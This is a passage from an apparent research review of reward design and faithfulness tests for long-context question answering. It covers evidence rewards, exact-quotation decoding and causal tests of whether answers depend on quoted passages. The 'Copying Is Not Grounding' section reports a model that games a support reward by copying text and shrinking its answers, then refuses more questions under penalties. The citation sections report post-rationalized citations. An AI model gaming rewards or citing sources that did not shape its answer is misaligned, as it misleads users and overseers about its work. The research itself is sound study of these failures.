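Every difference except the Amazon result is positive, though some are small. LongBench v2 has 503 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and a gain of 1.3 points proves little by itself. But Gao and Marttinen found gains of 1.0 to 1.3 points on all three models they trained. *CoEM* is more convincing here because it reports averages over three training runs and gives the answer reward the same weight in both versions.

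Yu and colleagues show how much the details of the reward can matter. A separate model measures how surprising each quotation is, first alone and then given the question and document. If the score falls from 4.0 to 0.4 for an unusual sentence and from 1.0 to 0.1 for an ordinary one, rewarding the absolute drop gives 3.6 and 0.9, which favours unusual text. Rewarding the relative drop gives 0.9 for both. On LongBench v2, training with the absolute reward scored 32.4, slightly below answer-only training, and training with the relative reward scored 36.2. Neither reward checks relevance directly. Almost any exact quotation becomes easy to predict given the document, so rewarding the drop may have much the same effect as CARE's check for genuine quotations.

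Gao and Marttinen's full method checks whether the evidence is useful. The model can add passages to a list or remove them, and each change earns a reward based on how much it helps a small, fixed model predict the correct answer. A passage not labelled as gold can therefore earn a reward if it helps. With this reward, Qwen2.5 14B scored 43.5 on LongBench v2, compared with 40.1 for the simple match against gold passages.

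### LoongRL: changing the questions instead

An answer-only reward is weak when a model can earn it without finding the evidence. In *LoongRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) addressed this by making the questions harder, while still rewarding only the answer. They took questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, added distractors until the input reached about 16,000 tokens, and then hid the question. The prompt gives a 32-character code. Somewhere in the input, that code is paired with a second code, which is paired with a third, and so on until the last one leads to the real question. Other chains lead to decoy questions. The model has to find the real question before it can answer it, but it could then still answer from memory.

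During training, the model began to plan, look up the facts for each step, reason about them and recheck uncertain ones, although the reward did not require any of this. The average score of Qwen2.5 7B on five LongBench question sets rose from 48.9 to 72.4. Training on the same number of ordinary questions instead of the hidden ones raised the score to 66.2, so most of the gain came from RL on ordinary questions and about a quarter from hiding them.

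The program's rule for marking answers made a similar difference. LoongRL counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or the reference contains it. Training with F1 as the reward gave an average of 65.1, and exact match gave 69.2. The 7-point spread across these marking rules is larger than any difference between answer-only and evidence rewards in the table above, so comparing studies that mark answers differently is risky.

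Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further in the same direction in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, training three Qwen3 models on about 14,000 examples of eight kinds, including hidden questions like LoongRL's, long maths problems and comparisons across several documents. Most of the rewards measured only how many words of the correct answer the model had given. Average scores on seven benchmarks rose by 3.2 to 7.2 points, more than with LoongRL's data in the same setup. Adding a reward from a language model that judged the reasoning lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 57.6 to 56.3.

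Xu and colleagues' data had no gold labels, so their judge, unlike Amazon's, had no gold passages to check against. They think this made its scores noisy. LoongRL had no version with an evidence reward, so it is still unknown whether rewarding a model for finding the right passages would add anything when the questions themselves require it to search its input.

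## Whether quoted evidence determines the answer

Most of the reward comparisons measured only whether answers were right. Other researchers score the evidence separately, usually calling this "faithfulness". Depending on the study, the word can mean that a quotation is genuine, that it supports a claim, or that the answer depended on it. Most published figures measure whether quotations are genuine or support a claim, and only a few experiments test whether the answer depended on them.

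### Asking for the evidence before the answer

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 125 questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database. Each prompt contained about 50 facts, written as triples such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". The standard prompt told the model to answer and then list the triples it had used, the same order as GopherCite. In a 1,500-trial experiment, requiring the evidence before the answer raised faithfulness by 0.028 and lowered F1 by 0.021, both on scales from 0 to 1.

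Faithfulness here is the share of the triples a model lists that match a triple in the prompt, so it measures how accurately the model copies. The higher score shows only that the models misquoted or invented slightly fewer triples, though Canedo treats it as improved grounding and concludes that this did not improve reasoning.

Both changes are small, and the paper gives no confidence interval for either. In another of its comparisons on the same questions, the 95% interval for a change in F1 ran from −0.019 to +0.031. With that much uncertainty, a fall of 0.021 could easily be due to chance. The experiment also used prompting rather than fine-tuning, and 50 triples take up only about 640 tokens when written as prose, so we can learn little from it about finding evidence in a long input.

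Another test in the same paper comes closer to measuring dependence. Canedo replaced all the triples with those from another question. When the prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge, F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231. It was 0.551 on questions they could answer without supplied facts and 0.006 on questions they couldn't, so nearly all the remaining correct answers came from memory. When the prompt told the models to use only the supplied facts, F1 with the wrong triples was 0.005. A plain instruction can therefore stop most answers from memory when the evidence is irrelevant. However, a test of dependence would need triples that contradict the remembered answers, and these didn't.

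### Exact quotations and the claims beside them

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, introduced FullCite, which follows each claim with a document number and an exact quotation. They compared three ways of getting the quotation without fine-tuning. In the prompted version, they told the model to quote exactly. In the constrained version, a program restricted quotations to text that occurred in the document. In the post-hoc version, the model wrote freely and a program then replaced each inexact quotation with the closest matching text from the document.

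The table shows two of their measures, both out of 100. The evidence score measures how well the model found the gold evidence. For similarity, a separate language model judges how close the claim and its quotation are in meaning. ASQA contains ambiguous general questions, BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and ExpertQA contains questions from 32 fields.

| Model and method | ASQA, evidence | ASQA, similarity | BioASQ, evidence | BioASQ, similarity | ExpertQA, evidence | ExpertQA, similarity |
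|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 12.8 | 56.6 | 6.2 | 64.9 | 5.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, constrained | 55.1 | 51.6 | 17.4 | 53.5 | 27.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, post-hoc | 61.9 | 52.2 | 24.2 | 56.8 | 28.4 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 12.4 | 63.6 | 28.8 | 69.4 | 16.0 | 69.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, constrained | 30.0 | 72.2 | 20.8 | 76.1 | 27.3 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, post-hoc | 41.8 | 73.5 | 20.9 | 71.9 | 30.1 | 69.0 |

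With Qwen3, both ways of enforcing exact quotation improved the evidence on every dataset, but similarity fell by 4 to 11 points. With Gemma 3, however, both measures improved on ASQA, while on BioASQ similarity rose and the evidence got worse.

Yeginbergen and colleagues advise caution about the trade-off, because a model that writes a claim and its quotation together will tend to make them sound alike, whether or not the source supports the claim. Some of Qwen3's drop may therefore be a loss of agreement that was only apparent. Similarity is also a poor test of support, since "Utzon was born in Copenhagen" and "Utzon was born in Aarhus" would probably score as very similar even though they contradict each other. FullCite, like GopherCite, writes each claim before its quotation, so the claim can't depend on the quotation.

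### Why rewarding support can teach copying

Training a model to write claims that its sources support seems like an obvious way to bring claim and evidence together. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show how this can go wrong. They used RL to train models that write several sentences from retrieved passages, and the reward was the share of sentences that a checking model judged to be supported. A copied sentence nearly always passes. If ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, and *s*_c and *s*_a are the support rates of copied sentences and of those the model wrote itself, the reward is

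*R* = *s*_a + ρ(*s*_c − *s*_a).

In a set of human-labeled answers, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the models' own sentences were unsupported. At those rates, increasing the share of copied sentences from 40% to 80% raises the reward from 0.92 to 0.96, even though the models' own sentences are no more reliable.

Training with GRPO led the model to this shortcut. On ASQA, Qwen3.5 9B's reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100, while the share of its words copied from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. Its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and its exact match score fell from 45.5 to 27.6. Penalties limited the copying, but the model refused more questions instead. A penalty for departing from its original behaviour held copying steady, but refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7% of questions. A penalty on copying itself reduced copying to 11.8%, but the model refused 64.5% of questions.

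Pham and colleagues propose authored-sentence credit instead. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- less than half of its words come from copied stretches of five words or more;
- the checker would not accept it on the basis of the question alone, which excludes empty sentences such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song;
- the passages support it.

They also changed how GRPO assigns credit. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same credit, while their version compares each sentence with all the others written for that question. In one printed example, an answer has a copied sentence, an empty one and a grounded one. Ordinary GRPO gives all three +0.5, while their version gives the grounded sentence +1.0 and the other two −1.0.

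Across four models and five question sets, this training cut the unsupported share of the models' own sentences by a median of 38%, and the models wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. On one of the sets, human annotators found that the share of unsupported sentences from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

The purpose of a retrieval step is to copy, so a rule against copying makes sense only for the answer that follows the closing marker. Even with that rule, the credit measures whether a passage supports the answer, not whether the answer depends on it. A remembered fact in the model's own words passes all three tests as long as some passage supports it.

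### What guaranteed extraction leaves out

Sometimes the exact words matter, as in an aircraft maintenance manual. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) developed a copying rule for such cases, constrained hybrid decoding (CHyD), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It works much like RecaLLM's rule, but ordinary square brackets switch it on and off, and the models have no special training.

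They tested the rule with three models on four sets of questions. With the rule, 98.1% to 100% of quotations occurred word for word in the supplied text. When the models put quotations in brackets without the rule, 37.1% to 96.4% did. The few failures with the rule seem to have come from the tokenizer. If the model writes the bracket and the next letter as a single token, such as "[S", the program doesn't recognise the marker and the rule never starts. Signé and colleagues suggest adding dedicated tokens to the vocabulary, which is what RecaLLM uses.

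The rule had little effect on how often the quotations exactly matched the reference answer, with average changes between −0.2 and +4.3 points. It roughly doubled the average time per answer, whereas RecaLLM's version added almost no time.

Like RecaLLM's rule, this rule guarantees that quotes are exact but not that they are relevant, as Signé and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't restrict anything outside the brackets.

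CHyD builds the quotation into the answer, as in "In the 1980s, radar was supplemented by [optronics]." This links the two more tightly than a quotation followed by a freely written answer. The bracketed text must be copied from the input, so if an experimenter changed every "Copenhagen" in the input to "Aarhus", the model could not write "[Copenhagen]", but it could still write "Copenhagen" outside the brackets. If the experimenter changed only passage 287, the model could still quote "Copenhagen" from any of the other 499 passages that contained it. Signé and colleagues mostly supplied only the correct passage, so their tests rarely gave the models another passage to quote.

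### Citations added after the answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. The paper calls it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that fits.

They tested for this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite its sources. The model read five documents for each question from Natural Questions. In Cohere's standard procedure, it first writes an answer without citations, then a version with them.

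The researchers took a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and ran the model again. The phrase alone is not evidence, so a model that cites by meaning should ignore it. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but not previously cited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

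Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5 7B and added a control in which they planted nothing. The control matters most for documents the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. If any citation of the document counts, the model cited it 79% to 90% of the time after planting and 100% of the time in the control, so the high rate after planting is not evidence that planting caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues checked the citation for the particular statement, so their 55% may not have this flaw.

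For relevant documents that the model hadn't cited, the control rate is zero by design. Planting four words in one of these documents moved the citation in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions and between 2.9% and 14.8% on three other datasets. These rates are far below 57%, partly because Wallat and colleagues left out cases where the model didn't repeat its statement. With nothing planted, the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of the Qwen model's answers. Even if every moved citation came from a group of that size, counting only that group would raise the 14.0% to at most about 23%. The rest of the gap must come from the model, the prompt or the choice of phrase.

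Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using RL that mainly rewarded right answers. None was more faithful than the original by this measure, which is consistent with a reward that ignores citations. The only statistically significant difference was a rise of 3.0 points for one agent on one set. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, though it required the agents to answer in a format they hadn't trained on.

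Another important limit of the test is that it measures what the citation depends on, not what the answer depends on. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage did contain those words, so the model may just have been following its instruction to cite the passages. Since the answer didn't change, the test can't show whether it came from the Ledger article or from memory.

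### An answer settled before the quotation

When a model writes its evidence first, it can't choose a quotation to match an answer already in its output. But it may have settled on an answer internally while reading the input. Let *a* be the answer it favours at that point. Its output could then come from

p(*a* | *q*, *c*) × p(*z* | *a*, *q*, *c*) × p(*y* | *a*),

where the model picks the quotation *z* because it agrees with *a*, and then writes *a* as its answer *y*. A reader would still see a quotation followed by an answer. In the Opera House example, a model that already favours Copenhagen could choose passage 287 because it contains that word.

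Training may even encourage this when the quotations in the examples were chosen with the answer already known, as in RAFT. The attention-blocking test that Qiu and colleagues used can't detect it.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published test. It uses tasks in which a model first writes structured notes that fully determine the right decision. In AVeriTeC, for example, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim and then judges whether the claim is true. The researchers edited the notes, left the original input unchanged and asked the model for the decision again.

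The table shows results for the two largest of their twelve models. The "own notes" columns give the percentage of decisions that agreed with the model's original notes, and the "edited notes" columns give the percentage that agreed with the edited ones.

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B, own notes | Llama 3.1 70B, edited notes | Qwen3 235B, own notes | Qwen3 235B, edited notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading a chemistry answer with a checklist | 70 | 77 | 83 | 83 |
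| Checking a claim (AVeriTeC) | 81 | 74 | 45 | 12 |
| Checking a statement against a table | 47 | 64 | 66 | 77 |
| Predicting a program's output | 60 | 47 | 74 | 17 |

The models followed edited notes well when grading, where the score is hard to work out without the checklist. They followed them least when they could solve the problem directly from the input. Qwen3 could work out the result of the short program without its notes, so it mostly ignored a false value in them. A long-context model is in a similar position after its retrieval step, because the documents are still in its context.

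Agreement between a model's decision and its notes before the edit also did not reliably show that the decision depended on the notes. On AVeriTeC, the twelve models' decisions agreed with their notes before the edit about 70% of the time on average, but both before and after it slightly less than half the time.

Edits that introduced a mistake generally changed the decision more often than edits that corrected one. If the same holds for quotations, a user who replaces a wrong passage with the right one can't assume the answer will change to match. The gap largely disappeared when a separate tool worked out the decision from the notes. Training the models to follow edited notes also helped a good deal, but prompting alone helped little.

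The result also depends on the test. To check whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, researchers have cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it, replaced it with dots, and made the model unlearn the facts behind a step. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to do better on one such test at a time, then checked the others. Among the four tests that alter the text, training for one improved another in only 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second.

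### Training that raises accuracy and weakens dependence

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, edited the documents in QASPER, a set of questions about research papers on language processing. For each question, they changed the fact that determined the answer, along with every mention that depended on it, and had the model answer again. Unlike in CofCA, the question stays the same, so the model could still give the old answer, which the edited document contradicts.

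They mainly studied on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes answers and a larger teacher model guides it token by token. In the table, bypass is the share of originally correct answers that the student kept after the document was changed to support a different answer.

| Training (Qwen3 4B) | Accuracy, original document | Accuracy, edited document | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
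| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
| SFT on answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 |
| SFT on the teacher's reasoning | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 |
| Standard distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| Distillation with paired documents | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| Distillation, teacher sees the key evidence | 60.6 | 52.6 | 14.8 |

Every ordinary kind of training made the student more accurate and less responsive to the document. Each model's bypass rate covers only the questions that model got right, so the rates are for slightly different sets of questions. But the share of all questions where the answer was right at first and then failed to change also rose, from about 10% to 19% with standard distillation. The increase in bypass was about 5 points on questions where the untrained student, without the document, had the weakest preference for the original answer, and about 20 points where it had the strongest.

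Training on pairs of documents that support different answers to the same question partly fixed this, because a remembered answer can be right for only one of them. Showing the teacher the exact evidence worked better and gave the highest accuracy, even though the student never saw that evidence marked. So information about which passage matters can improve both accuracy and dependence on the document, at least when people have already marked the passages. But the students had no retrieval step, so the study doesn't show whether writing one would have reduced bypass.

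### Swapping the passage after the model has written it

Editing only the document also changes the quotation, so it can't show which one the answer followed. Editing both, so that the document, the quotation and the model's memory each give a different city, would show which the model used. Suppose the model, given no documents, says Utzon was born in Copenhagen. The experimenter edits passage 287 to give his birthplace as Aarhus, and the model copies that passage. When the closing marker appears, a program changes "Aarhus" to "Odense" in the copy, and the model goes on to answer.

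| Answer | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Odense | The quotation |
| Aarhus | The document |
| Copenhagen | Memory |

If 60% of answers to many such questions matched the altered quotation, 25% matched the document and 15% matched the model's memory, 85% of the answers would depend on text the model was given, but only 60% would depend on the quotation that a reader would check.

Part of this design already exists. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* describes inserting text into a model's reasoning so that the model continues as if it had written the text. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes swapping the documents between the reasoning and the answer, so a model can reason from distractors and then answer with the gold evidence in view. A passage swap would instead change the model's own quotation and leave the documents unchanged.

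The swap needs some controls. Rewording the quotation without changing the city should leave the answer unchanged. Repeating the run with no edit would show how often answers vary anyway, and Khan and Bhuyan's control shows why this baseline is needed. The experimenter would also have to edit any other passage that gives the birthplace as Copenhagen, since an answer taken from that passage would look as if it came from the model's memory.

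"Aarhus" would be the hardest answer to interpret. The quotation might have had no effect on the answer, or the model might have detected that the quotation no longer matched the document and followed the document, which a user would probably want. Running the model again with only the question and the altered quotation would help distinguish these cases. If it then answered "Odense", it can use a quotation but gives priority to the document.

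The same questions could test whether a retrieval step reduces reliance on memory. An experimenter would give the edited documents to a direct-answer model and a retrieve-first model with otherwise identical training, without altering the quotations, and count how often each still answered "Copenhagen". There seems to be no published result of this kind for models fine-tuned to retrieve first. Neither test requires training any models beyond those being compared, and 400 questions would measure each share with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points.
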